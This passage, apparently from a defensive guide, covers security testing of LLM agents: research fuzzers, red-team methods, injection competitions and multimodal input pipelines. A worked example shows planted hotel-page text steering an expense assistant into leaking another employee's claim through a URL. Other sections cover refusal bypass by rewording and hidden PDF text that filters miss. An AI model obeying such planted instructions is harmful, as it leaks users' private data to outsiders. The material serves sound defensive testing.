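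Conventional fuzzers mutate bytes by flipping bits, deleting characters or duplicating blocks of data. This works well on software such as an image decoder, because a slightly damaged file can make it run rarely used code. But flipping a few bits in the taxi question only introduces typos. The model will probably infer what the employee meant or ask her to rephrase, and it is very unlikely to pick a different tool. To reach another function, the fuzzer has to generate a different request in words the model can interpret. Byte-level mutation is still useful for testing the software that decodes receipt photos, since that software runs before the model.

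The feedback that conventional greybox fuzzers use also works poorly for agents. These fuzzers keep inputs that make the program take a new branch. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's behaviour comes mainly from the model, so two very different actions can run much the same surrounding code. Their fuzzer keeps inputs that lead to a new sequence of tool calls. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks for testing prompt injection, it was 33% more effective than a black-box fuzzer at finding injection weaknesses, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. The expense assistant's two tools allow few distinct sequences, so its testers would also need to use the tools' arguments as feedback.

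### How AgentFuzz works towards a sink

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, a directed greybox fuzzer, meaning one designed to reach particular sinks. AgentFuzz found the document-search flaw described earlier, in which a tool with permission checks passed part of its argument to a function that ran it as code.

AgentFuzz first uses static analysis to find each place where the program calls a dangerous function. It then traces backward through the callers and collects the names of their classes and methods. For the document-search flaw, this trace led from the code-running function to the `similarity_search` method of the `ElasticsearchPermissionCheck` class.

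An LLM then writes a seed from these names. Developers usually name components after what they do, so the LLM can infer that this one searches documents and checks permissions, and it writes an ordinary request for such a search. This step contributed more than any other tested. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws with these seeds and 19 with stock attack prompts from existing scanners in their place.

The agent in this example also had a plain document search and a web search. A request to "find documents" might lead the model to choose the plain search, which doesn't contain the flaw. AgentFuzz therefore scores each request by

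score = 0.5 × *S* + 0.5 × *D* − *P*.

*S* is an LLM's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the methods that ran match the target component's purpose. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the shortest control-flow distance from any method that ran to the sink. If the analyser can't find a route, *D* is zero. *P* is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already selected the request, plus 0.1 for each time it has selected the request's call chain.

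With these weights, meaning counts for far more than distance, since *S* can add five points while *D* adds at most half a point to a request that has not reached the sink. This helps with agents because looking up tools by name leaves gaps in the control-flow graph. In the paper's example, four requests aimed at the permission-check tool all had a distance score of zero, so only the rating for meaning could separate them.

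The penalty stops the fuzzer from working on one promising request forever. Suppose two requests for the same call chain have ratings of 10 and 8 and no distance score. The first starts one point ahead, and after the fuzzer selects it five times, the two are level.

AgentFuzz has two ways to change the selected request. The first, the functionality mutator, uses an LLM to rewrite the request to make the application's model choose the right component. This LLM has access to the earlier attempts, their scores and the methods that ran. In the example, the mutator would add that the search should include permission checks.

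The argument mutator changes the request so that the tool's argument meets the conditions in the code. The permission-check tool, for example, runs the dangerous function only if its argument contains a certain keyword. AgentFuzz finds the first condition that the run failed to meet and calculates an argument that would pass, using a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Because AgentFuzz can change only the request, it looks for the longest text that the request and the argument share, and replaces that text in the request with the new value. If the request asked for documents containing "Agent" and the tool received "Agent", it replaces that word.

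This matching relies on the model copying part of the request into the argument. If the model summarises or translates that part instead, AgentFuzz might find no useful match.

An LLM chooses between the mutators after each run. Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value into the part of the request that flows there. Its oracle monitors the dangerous function and reports a flaw if the test value appears in the code or command the function is about to execute.

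### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service. It found 828 calls to dangerous functions and 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents. Thirteen were code injection, ten were server-side request forgery and five were command injection. The other six were SQL injection or template injection. In template injection, a program treats an attacker's text as a page template and runs the expressions in it.

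The researchers reviewed all 34 reports and judged every one to be a real flaw, so they report a precision of 100%. They then replaced the harmless test values with harmful ones and were able to exploit all 34 flaws on their test servers. Fourteen flaws required prompt injection to get past the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and five required a way around restrictions on the code that the agent could run. According to the detailed list of flaws, 17 required neither.

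The paper's breakdown by application lists 23 CVE identifiers (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), but another passage gives 27. An identifier shows that an outside body accepted the report, but the developer may still dispute it.

Liu and colleagues had no independent list of flaws to compare with AgentFuzz's results. AgentFuzz found 34 of the 35 flaws in a set they assembled, but the set came mainly from its own findings, so this is weak evidence of how much it misses. They also read a sample of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged, which is more informative. They found that users could not influence the data in 78 of these calls, strict checks protected four, and one was vulnerable.

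If that proportion held for all of the roughly 790 unflagged calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws. But this estimate is weak because it rests on one case in 83, and its 95% confidence interval extends to about 50 flaws.

### ChainFuzzer and flaws that need several tools

AgentFuzz sends one prompt and follows it to one vulnerable component, but some attacks need several tools. *ChainFuzzer* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. It has then run a stranger's code, even though each tool worked as expected.

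Wu and colleagues' ChainFuzzer first looks for tools whose inputs can reach a dangerous function. It then looks for other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly, as when a search tool returns an address to a download tool, or through a file or database. Many of these combinations are technically possible but make no sense as a task, so an LLM discards those that no agent would plausibly carry out.

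The 20 applications in the test had 998 tools, of which 199 contained a dangerous function that the tool's inputs could reach. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 candidate chains that ended at one of these. The researchers checked 200 chains by hand and found every link correct in 183.

ChainFuzzer must then get the agent to follow the chain, but the agent may skip a step, choose another tool or pass the wrong file name. ChainFuzzer runs a first prompt, compares the tool calls with the intended chain, and has an LLM repair the part of the prompt that failed. For instance, if the agent tries to run a file it never saved, the repaired prompt tells it to save the file first. On the 200 sampled chains, with ten runs each, these repairs raised the share of runs that completed the chain from 27.05% to 95.45%.

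That improvement makes testing more efficient, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary request would lead an agent along the same chain. The repaired prompts spell out the steps in detail. A malicious user could write such a prompt, but an attacker who controls only a web page would have to rely on whatever the user happened to ask.

ChainFuzzer then puts test content into either the user's message or something the agent reads. If the model refuses, the fuzzer varies the form of the content and tries again. On a sample of 100 flaws, this raised the share of successful attempts from 18.2% to 88.6%. ChainFuzzer had already confirmed every flaw in the sample, so 88.6% is not an estimate of its success rate on untested chains. The increase does show that a refusal is weak evidence that the code behind the model is safe.

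Wu and colleagues report 365 unique vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, and without chain extraction the fuzzer found only the other 63. Fixing them all would probably take fewer than 365 repairs, because the chains ended at no more than 199 tools, and one check in a tool that runs commands might stop every chain that leads to it.

### When running code is the tool's purpose

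Many agents have a tool for running code or commands, and coding agents need one. ChainFuzzer's oracle for command execution requires only that test content influence the arguments of a function that runs commands. A coding agent that does as its user asks would meet this condition. For code execution, the oracle also requires an observable effect, but ordinary use of a Python tool would produce one.

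The document-search flaw that AgentFuzz reports is easier to judge, because nobody would expect a search with permission checks to run code. A calculator that runs arbitrary Python also does more than its purpose requires, and Liu and colleagues recommend a library function that evaluates only arithmetic. If a tool is supposed to run code, whether this is a vulnerability depends on who supplied the code and what it can access. The table gives one way to decide.

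| Who supplied the code | Where it ran | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user's own computer, with the user's permissions | Normally the intended function |
| The user | A container with nothing in it but that user's files | Intended, unless the code can get out of the container |
| The user | A server that holds other people's data or the company's keys | A flaw |
| A stranger, through a web page or file | Anywhere it can reach the user's data | A flaw, even if the user asked for the task |

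Of ChainFuzzer's 365 findings, 200 involved running commands or code. The test content came from the user's message in 135 of these and from outside material in the other 65. Whether the 135 are flaws depends mainly on how a company deploys the application. The other 65 are more worrying, although isolation could still limit the damage. The total does not separate the two groups, so readers of any fuzzing report should ask for this breakdown.

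AgentFuzz reported fewer vulnerabilities than ChainFuzzer, but its results are better supported, with 23 CVE identifiers and a manual check of every finding. Wu and colleagues mention no CVE identifiers or developer responses for ChainFuzzer, and the link to their supporting files was still a placeholder in the March 2026 paper. Their findings may all be real, but the evidence so far comes from ChainFuzzer's own oracles.

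### Using up memory and disk space

An attacker can make an agent unusable without running code or changing a query, by getting it to store more data than the server can hold. Luo, Dai and colleagues built AgentDoS to find these denial-of-service flaws (*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, 2026).

How an attacker can exhaust an agent's memory or disk space depends on when the agent releases it. If the agent does so after each answer, a single request has to use it all. Data kept for a whole chat session can accumulate over many messages, and files that are never deleted can accumulate over many sessions. One real agent stopped each download after 30 seconds and limited the number of turns in a session, but it kept the files after the session ended, so an attacker could fill the disk by opening new sessions and downloading more files.

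AgentDoS looks in the code for operations that store data and uses static analysis to work out when the agent releases it. An LLM writes requests for the relevant function, as in AgentFuzz, but the feedback also includes resource use. AgentDoS records the highest use during the run for data that disappears after the answer, and how much is left afterward for data that persists. One mutator tries to reach the storing operation, and another then tries to make it store more.

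The oracle reports a possible flaw if the agent stops responding during the storing operation. AgentDoS found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. The flaws had received 15 CVE identifiers, all for flaws in three of the agents. Developers also confirmed at least two of the others. AutoGPT's developers responded by limiting each download to 100 MB and deleting the agent's working files after each task.

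The time to failure depends on the server. Luo and colleagues gave each agent the minimum memory and disk space stated in its documentation, or 4 GB and 10 GB if none was stated, and hosted test files of about 30 GB. A larger server would handle some of these requests, but it would still fill up eventually if the agent never deletes its files.

AgentDoS's results depended on its feedback and oracle. With the same target operations and oracle, AgentFuzz found only three of 38 flaws. In 30 cases, it reached the operation but had no way to increase resource use. In the other five, it opened a new session for every prompt, so the data never accumulated.

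The 38 flaws consisted of AgentDoS's 36 findings and two that the researchers found when they read 103 of the operations it had not flagged. AgentDoS had a recall of 94.7% on this set, but the sample suggests a much lower figure. If the same rate held across all of the nearly 2,000 unflagged operations, AgentDoS would have missed about 39 flaws, more than it found. The 95% confidence interval for missed flaws is wide, from about 5 to 135. The researchers classed another two operations in the sample as impractical to attack, partly because an attack would take over 24 hours, though an attacker with a script could easily wait that long.

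AgentDoS measures memory and disk space, so it would not detect an attack on the expense assistant that only increases the cost of model calls. *OTora* describes attacks of this kind, which leave the agent's answer correct but make it reason for longer or call more tools. To fuzz for excessive costs, the team could use the number of tokens and tool calls per question as feedback, and have the oracle report any question that exceeds a fixed limit.

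### Fuzzing without the code

AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and AgentDoS all analyse source code, which the buyer of a commercial agent usually doesn't have. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a black-box fuzzer for indirect prompt injection. The fuzzer starts with a set of injection templates, places them in content the agent will read, and scores them by their results.

AgentVigil uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which template to vary next. Each variation becomes a branch of the template it came from. The search spends most of its attempts on branches that have done well, but also returns to less-tested ones in case their early failures were bad luck.

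AgentVigil succeeded in 71% of cases on AgentDojo against agents using OpenAI's o3-mini, and in 70% on a set of adversarial web tasks against agents using GPT-4o. These rates were nearly double those of handwritten attacks. Both models are old, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to current agents.

The percentages are attack success rates, so they are not comparable with AgentFuzz's count of 34 flaws. AgentVigil shows that an outsider can steer the agent, but it cannot identify a faulty line of code, and there may not be one. If the company also has the code, it can use AgentVigil's successful inputs as seeds for a greybox fuzzer.

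### What it costs

The table shows the average cost of testing one application. The first and third rows give CPU time, while ChainFuzzer's figure is elapsed time.

| Fuzzer | Time | Tokens | Reported cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 3.5 hours | 0.69 million | At most $6.90 |
| ChainFuzzer | 3.4 hours | 6.04 million | Not reported |
| AgentDoS | 6.0 hours | 9.32 million | About $44 |

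The computing costs are small compared with a tester's wages, but they will grow with the number of dangerous calls in the application because the fuzzer works on each in turn. AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on a call and AgentDoS up to 20. Liu and colleagues also report an average of 121.8 minutes to find a flaw. This is the total running time divided by the 34 flaws found, including time spent on the six agents in which AgentFuzz found nothing, so it is not a reliable guide to when the first flaw will appear.

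Preparation takes more human work because the team has to install the application, identify the interfaces for sending messages and ending sessions, and insert the code that records each run. Luo and colleagues say that adding their instrumentation usually took less than ten minutes per agent, but they had built the tool themselves. AgentFuzz's code is public, but AgentDoS is available only to researchers whose requests its developers approve. A company that adapts either one should allow several days for the first application.

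Somebody also has to review the findings. In the expense assistant, ten questions that put a quotation mark into the same SQL command all expose the same flaw. The team can group findings by sink and failed check, then give the developer the shortest input from each group.

### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer can't find a flaw in a function it never reaches. The model may never call a rarely used tool, or the code may require an argument that the fuzzer cannot produce. For example, AgentFuzz could not satisfy a complicated pattern check guarding a code-running function in one agent. That check was safe, but a faulty one of similar complexity could have hidden a real flaw.

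A clean result means little for a sink that no input reached, so the report should give the number of runs that reached each sink. If no run reached a sink, the tester can use an assumed-breach test there instead.

The list of sinks also limits the search. AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer both look for functions that run code or commands, send web requests, query databases or process templates. Neither list includes ordinary file operations, a common source of flaws in the collection Shen and colleagues studied. A team that adopts one of these tools should compare the tool's list with the inventory and add any missing sinks.

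Some harms leave no technical trace for an oracle to detect. If the expense assistant's query tool omits the employee check, a request for a colleague's claims produces a valid SQL command and a normal answer. The fuzzer will detect this leak only if the team has planted a secret in those claims. Detecting wrong advice about a spending limit would require a human or LLM judge.

Fuzzing is also weak at finding flaws that need a long setup. AgentFuzz tests single prompts, and the one flaw found in a sample of 83 calls it hadn't flagged needed two. The agent stored text from the first prompt and passed it to a dangerous function during the second. The expense assistant could have a similar flaw if it saved a merchant's name from a receipt and used it three weeks later in a monthly report. A fuzzer that restores the database before every run would erase the saved name, so the team would have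 to write a seed that uploads the receipt, moves the test clock forward and then requests the report.

The test environment can also hide flaws. Wu and colleagues note that a chain ending in a web request may fail because the network blocks the request or a login is missing. The traffic block on the expense assistant's test copy can have the same effect. To test whether the page-fetching tool would contact the company's internal systems, the team needs to add a harmless server at an internal address and let the assistant reach it.

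## Red-team testing by people and by automated attackers

A red team works towards a harmful goal, such as extracting a colleague's claims from the expense assistant, whereas a fuzzer sends an input, scores the result and chooses the next input. The red team may need several steps to reach its goal, some of which do no damage by themselves.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step attack by Microsoft's AI red team. The testers first found the names of an application's internal functions, then used indirect prompt injection to generate a script that called those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data. A fuzzer that looked only for leaked user data would have scored the first step as a failure.

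### From a goal to a report

A red-team test usually has seven stages:

1. The team chooses a goal from the harms in its threat model and decides what evidence would prove success.
2. It maps the application by using it normally, and notes which tools the model calls, what outside text it reads and what it remembers.
3. It forms a hypothesis about a route to the goal.
4. It tries the simplest version of the attack.
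5. It works out what stopped the attempt, then changes the attack or drops the hypothesis.
6. When an attempt succeeds, it confirms the impact by repeating the attack from a saved state and running the same test without the malicious content.
7. It writes a report from which a developer can repeat the attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing goals by working backward from possible damage. A team that starts with a favourite technique can easily spend a week proving something that doesn't matter to the company.

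The team can also use the mapping to decide what not to test. For example, a small model may not understand a disguised instruction that a larger model would follow, so testing for it would waste time. Microsoft's testers also found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as attacks calculated from the model's internals, which most commercial systems don't expose.

Testers should sometimes behave like ordinary users. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when somebody triggers it by accident than when an attacker has to work to produce it.

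### A planted price list

Suppose the team wants to know whether someone who controls a hotel's website could obtain an employee's expense claim. In the isolated test copy, the tester creates a claim for an invented employee, Ana, with a random reference number that appears nowhere else. A page on the team's local server stands in for the hotel's price list. The attack succeeds only if that server receives Ana's reference number.

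The tester logs in as another invented employee, Ben, and asks whether his hotel bill matches the price list. The trace shows that the assistant looks up Ben's claim, fetches the page and adds its text to the model's next prompt. The model can then call either tool again. The tester hypothesizes that text on the page can make the model request a second page and put claim data in the address.

On the first attempt, the assistant only answers Ben's question. The trace shows that the program cut off the page before the planted text, so the model never received it, and the tester moves the text to the top of the page. On the second attempt, the server receives a reference number, but it is Ben's. The trace shows that the model supplies the employee number to the query tool, so the tester uses the planted text to ask for Ana's claim. On the third attempt, the server receives Ana's reference number.

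To confirm the result, the tester restores the saved state and repeats the attack 30 times. Ana's number reaches the server in 11 of those runs, and in none of 30 runs with an ordinary price list. The tester then changes the program to take the employee number from the login session. This protects Ana's claim, but Ben's still leaks, so the developer also needs to restrict the addresses that the page-fetching tool can reach.

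Microsoft's team describes its findings with a standard set of headings, which would suit this one:

| Heading | Entry for the expense assistant |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant, with its code and model versions |
| Actor | Someone who controls a hotel's website and has no login |
| Tactics and techniques | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through a tool call |
| Procedure | Restore the saved state, serve the planted page and ask Ben's question; 11 of 30 runs succeeded |
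| Weakness | The query tool accepts any employee number, the page-fetching tool accepts any address, and the model follows text on the page |
| Impact | An outsider obtains an employee's claim when another employee asks about the hotel |

Listing all three weaknesses shows the developer that fixing the tools would stop this attack even if the model still followed the planted text.

### What Microsoft reported from 100 products

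Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including models and complete applications. It concentrated on application security in 2021 and later spent more of its effort on harmful content.

Some of the flaws were unrelated to a model's behaviour. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, so an attacker could upload a malicious video that made the server send requests to internal systems. Testing only the model would have missed this flaw. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

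Other operations examined harms that are harder to define. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the testers wrote prompts about people at work without stating anyone's gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the results by hand. They also connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish.

As the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team built PyRIT to generate prompts, run attacks and score responses. People still chose which risks to examine and designed attacks that combined several weaknesses. LLM judges were good enough for simple tasks such as detecting hate speech, but the team needed human experts for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity.

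The account is useful for planning a red-team operation, but not for estimating how many flaws it would find. This is because Microsoft's staff describe five selected cases from their own work and don't give the total number of findings, the hours spent or the flaws that other people found later.

### People, prompt libraries and automated attackers

A team can also test the application with a fixed library of attack prompts or with an automated attacker, a model that writes prompts and may revise them after each response. Automated attackers overlap with black-box fuzzers such as AgentVigil. The table compares the usual strengths and weaknesses of each option.

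| | Human testers | Fixed prompt library | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Days of skilled work for each application | Minutes of computing, plus the work of keeping the library current | Many model calls, plus setup and review |
| Variety | Wide, but depends on the tester | Limited to the prompts in the library | Many wordings, though often based on a few starting ideas |
| Repeatability | Poor unless the tester records every step | The inputs are identical each time, but responses vary | A new search may take a different course; saved prompts can be sent again |
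| Blind spots | Unfamiliar techniques and tedious combinations | New attacks and features specific to the application | Harms its grader does not recognise and routes it cannot use |

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a small test of an automated attacker. The security consultancy built a deliberately vulnerable chatbot with tools for retrieving documents and sending email. These tools were meant for administrators alone, but only the prompt enforced this rule. One model wrote requests as an ordinary user, and another graded the chatbot's responses.

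The grader reported that the chatbot had resisted 93.33% of the attacks. A manual review found one successful attack that the grader had missed, which reduced the figure to 86.66%. One response changed the result by nearly seven points, so there must have been only 15 test cases, with two successful attacks. When the attacker could revise its prompts over repeated attempts, the chatbot resisted 73.3%, so four attacks succeeded. The revisions may have helped, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

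An auditor could have found the same flaw by reading the code and the prompt. The automated attack added evidence that the flaw was exploitable with that model.

Revising an attack matters much more when the application has a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence often defeat it even after it has passed fixed tests, with success rates above 90% against most of 12 published defences.

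On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers succeeded in all of them. The human result came from a competition with over 500 participants, so it does not show that one tester would outperform the program. Two testers hired for a week would probably achieve less than the competition did.

People and models can also work together. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined general hacking challenges rather than attacks on LLM-integrated applications. On the hardest challenge it analysed, one human-AI team solved the whole first part and got much further than any fully automated team. But when people passed on only the original instructions, the system did no better than the automated ones, so the advantage seems to have come from what the people knew about the problem.

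### A 279-prompt library and an evolutionary search

In his University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) compared a fixed library of attack prompts with an automated attacker. He collected 279 prompts from hacking contests, an industry red-teaming competition and published research, and built three versions of a chatbot to attack.

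Target A had a basic prompt. Target B had a longer prompt with instructions to resist injection and refuse requests containing certain keywords. Target C was target B with a searchable document store that included restricted content. Only 197 of the prompts applied to targets A and B, because the other 82 were for attacking the document store. An LLM judge scored the responses.

| Target | Successful library prompts | Success rate | Generation in which the evolutionary search succeeded |
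|---|---|---|---|
| A, basic prompt | 109 of 197 | 55% | 3 |
| B, hardened prompt | 34 of 197 | 17% | 5 |
| C, with document store | 54 | Unclear | 4 |

The thesis gives lower overall rates, 39% for target A and 12% for target B, because it divides by all 279 prompts. Its totals for target C include only 99 classified responses, so the rate there is uncertain. In a separate check on target C that is easier to interpret, Jannawar placed ten unique strings in restricted documents, and four appeared in the chatbot's answers.

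The longer prompt helped, at least against these attacks. Of 52 prompts that sought sensitive data, 46% succeeded on target A and 8% on target B, counting responses that the judge marked as possible successes.

The evolutionary search started with ten jailbreak prompts from the library. In each generation, it sent a set of prompts to the chatbot, scored the responses with fixed rules, kept the best prompts and had an LLM rewrite them. An attack counted as a breakthrough if it scored at least 0.85 out of 1. Jannawar ran the search once on each target, and it succeeded every time.

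He concludes that the search found weaknesses that the fixed library could not, but the reported results do not establish this. The library had already succeeded 34 times against target B, and two of the search's ten starting prompts had worked there unchanged. The two methods also used different oracles. An LLM judge scored the library, while keyword and length rules largely determined the search's score. The thesis mentions other targets on which the whole library failed and the search then succeeded, but its results tables do not include them. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues are much better evidence that adapting an attack helps.

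The thesis also includes a timed comparison with manual testing on target B:

| Measure | Library and evolutionary search | Manual testing |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | About 18 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| Time to first finding | About 3 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Successful attacks | 34 | 16 |
| OWASP categories covered, out of five | 5 | 3 |
| Findings the other method missed | 4 | 1 |

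The automated test was faster and covered more categories, which is plausible for a script whose prompts are already written. The counts of successful attacks are less informative, since several prompts can expose the same flaw. There was only one manual session, and the thesis words several conclusions as expectations rather than results. Still, the manual session revealed something that both the library and the search had missed.

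### Two public competitions

Public competitions can recruit many more attackers than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The organisers gave simulated agents tools and rules, hid the names of the models, and paid participants for making the agents break the rules. Automated judges scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

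*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week successor that tested only indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action without revealing it in its final answer to the user. A program usually checked the action, and an LLM judge scored the answer.

| | 2025 competition | Successor |
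|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The models, tasks and definitions of success changed between the two competitions, so the similar success rates do not mean that agents were equally secure in both.

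In the 2025 competition, participants made every model break the rules in every target scenario. Their success rate was 5.7% with direct injection and 27.1% with indirect injection. For attacks that tried to make an agent perform a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. These rates are per user session, which probably explains why they are higher than the rate per attempt. Participants chose their own attacks, so the difference between direct and indirect injection may partly reflect which scenarios they picked. Even so, the expense assistant's testers have good reason to spend more time on receipts and web pages than on the text box.

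In the successor, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Both models are now old. The attackers also had the unusual advantages of being able to read the earlier conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

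The researchers then sent 2,679 of the successful attacks to every model again. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed library of attacks developed against weak models can therefore give a very misleading result, since an application may pass because the attacks are poor.

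According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers held further rounds of the competition on newer models between early 2026 and August. Gray Swan has also launched a three-week bug bounty for indirect injection against production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model as an agent. The bounty should be closer to the work of a company's own red team, because participants attack real products rather than simulated ones.

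### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose two testers attack the expense assistant for two weeks without success. This is reassuring only if they tried the attacks that matter, and nobody can list all of those, because an attack can use any wording, in any language, spread over any number of conversations, receipts and web pages.

The 95% limits from repeated runs apply only to the input that the tester repeated. Trying a hundred different attacks gives no such limit on the success rate of an untried attack, because the attacks a tester thinks of are not a random sample of all possible attacks. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that failing to break a defence does not prove it is robust.

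The result also depends on who did the testing and for how long. In the successor competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. In four of the five groups, a single participant contributed every attack, so a team without such a person might have missed the entire group.

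More time would have produced more successes, because for every model the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. At Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% success rate, a team making 100 independent attempts would have had a 61% chance of no successes. Real attempts are not independent, and some attackers are much better than others, but a small test could still miss weaknesses that a larger one would find.

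A result also applies only to the version tested. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been part of the competition. The newer model was more resistant, but a company cannot assume that every update will improve resistance.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed industry cases and research and concluded that the meaning of red-teaming and its possible role in regulation are still unclear. They warn that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". A report with only the line "the red team found no critical issues" deserves this criticism, because a reader can't tell whether the testers spent two hours or two months.

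Besides the usual records, a useful report on an unsuccessful test would state the goals, the testers' experience, the hours spent, and each hypothesis, and explain why each attack failed. If the query tool rejected Ana's employee number because it did not match the login session, the developer has evidence that this check works. But if the model did not act on the planted page, another wording might succeed.

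Despite these limits, red-teaming is useful because it can find failures that nobody had specified. A fuzzer needs an oracle, and a fixed library contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue that safety benchmarks make it easy to compare models on known harms, while red teams can discover new kinds of harm and examine risks specific to one application.

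For example, a tester might ask the expense assistant about a colleague's travel. The assistant might refuse to show the colleague's claims but mention that she has used her hotel allowance in a particular town. If the company is secretly negotiating to buy a firm there, that answer could reveal the deal. The team would not have planted a secret to detect this leak, because nobody had thought of a hotel allowance as sensitive. Once the tester has noticed the leak, the team can write an oracle for it and add the question to its fixed library, so that a script can check for the leak after every change.

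## Testing image, audio and document inputs

A typed question reaches the expense assistant's model almost unchanged, but software converts a receipt photo or a voice note before the model receives it. Each conversion can add, lose or alter content, so in multi-modal boundary testing the tester checks each result. Suppose the company now also accepts hotel invoices as PDFs, which gives the assistant a sixth input channel.

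### From the file to the model

A receipt photo goes through five steps:

1. The program decodes the file into pixels.
2. It makes a smaller copy if the photo exceeds a size limit.
3. Text-recognition software extracts the printed words from the original, where small print is clearer.
4. A filter checks those words for signs of prompt injection.
5. The model receives the smaller copy along with the employee's question.

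The program decodes a voice note and adjusts its sampling rate (the number of measurements per second). Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording for the filter, and the program sends the model either the transcript or the recording.

A PDF usually contains text that software can extract without displaying the page. The company's parser extracts this text for the filter. The program may then send the model the extracted text, pictures of the pages, or the original file, which the model provider converts.

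At each step, the tester asks whether the employee, the filter and the model receive the same content. In this version of the assistant, they may not:

| Input | Employee | Filter | Model | What the filter could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt photo | Full-size photo | Words from the full-size photo | Smaller copy | Words that appear only in the smaller copy |
| Voice note | Recording | Transcript | Recording | Speech that the transcript omits |
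| PDF invoice | Displayed pages | Text from the company's parser | Original file, which the provider converts | Hidden text that only the provider's software extracts |

Parsers differ in whether they extract hidden text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports that a common extraction tool ignores text in a hidden PDF layer, while ChatGPT's interface extracts it.

Testers can instrument a copy of the application to save the output of every step, then compare the saved versions. If they differ, the best fix is usually to run the filter on the final version of the input, after all conversions.

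The provider may still convert the file again where the team cannot see it. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes a harmless check for cropping. The tester puts short strings near the edges of an image and asks the model to report them. If the model misses only those strings, the provider has probably cropped the image.

### The parity test

A parity test sends the same harmless instruction through each channel and compares the results. For the expense assistant, the instruction could be to end the answer with a random marker word. The oracle should check whether the answer ends with the marker, because an answer that only reports the instruction will also contain it.

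The tester keeps the wording and the employee's question the same in every version. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) does the same with harmful requests, using a test set that presents each one in 11 forms, including typed text, black text on a white image, synthetic speech, and a mix of text and image that each contain part of the request.

The text version of a prompt injection test should put the injected instructions on a web page the assistant fetches rather than in the question box, because the assistant is supposed to follow the employee's own instructions. For the same reason, the injected instructions in the spoken version should come from a second voice in the background of the voice note.

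Each version needs two controls. One is a file without the instruction, which should never produce the marker. The other replaces the instruction with an ordinary fact, such as a table number, and the tester asks the assistant for that fact. This second control matters because a model may produce no harmful answer only because it misunderstood the input, and *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) gives examples of this.

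Suppose the team runs every version 30 times, which gives it a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs 10% of the time. The clean files never produce the marker. The other results, also invented, are:

| Location of the instruction | Filter received it | Model received it | Marker in answer | Ordinary fact correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched web page | 30 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Receipt photo | 0 | 30 | 8 | 29 |
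| Background voice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Visible PDF text | 30 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Hidden PDF text | 0 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Split between photo and PDF | 30 (PDF half only) | 30 | 6 | 29 |

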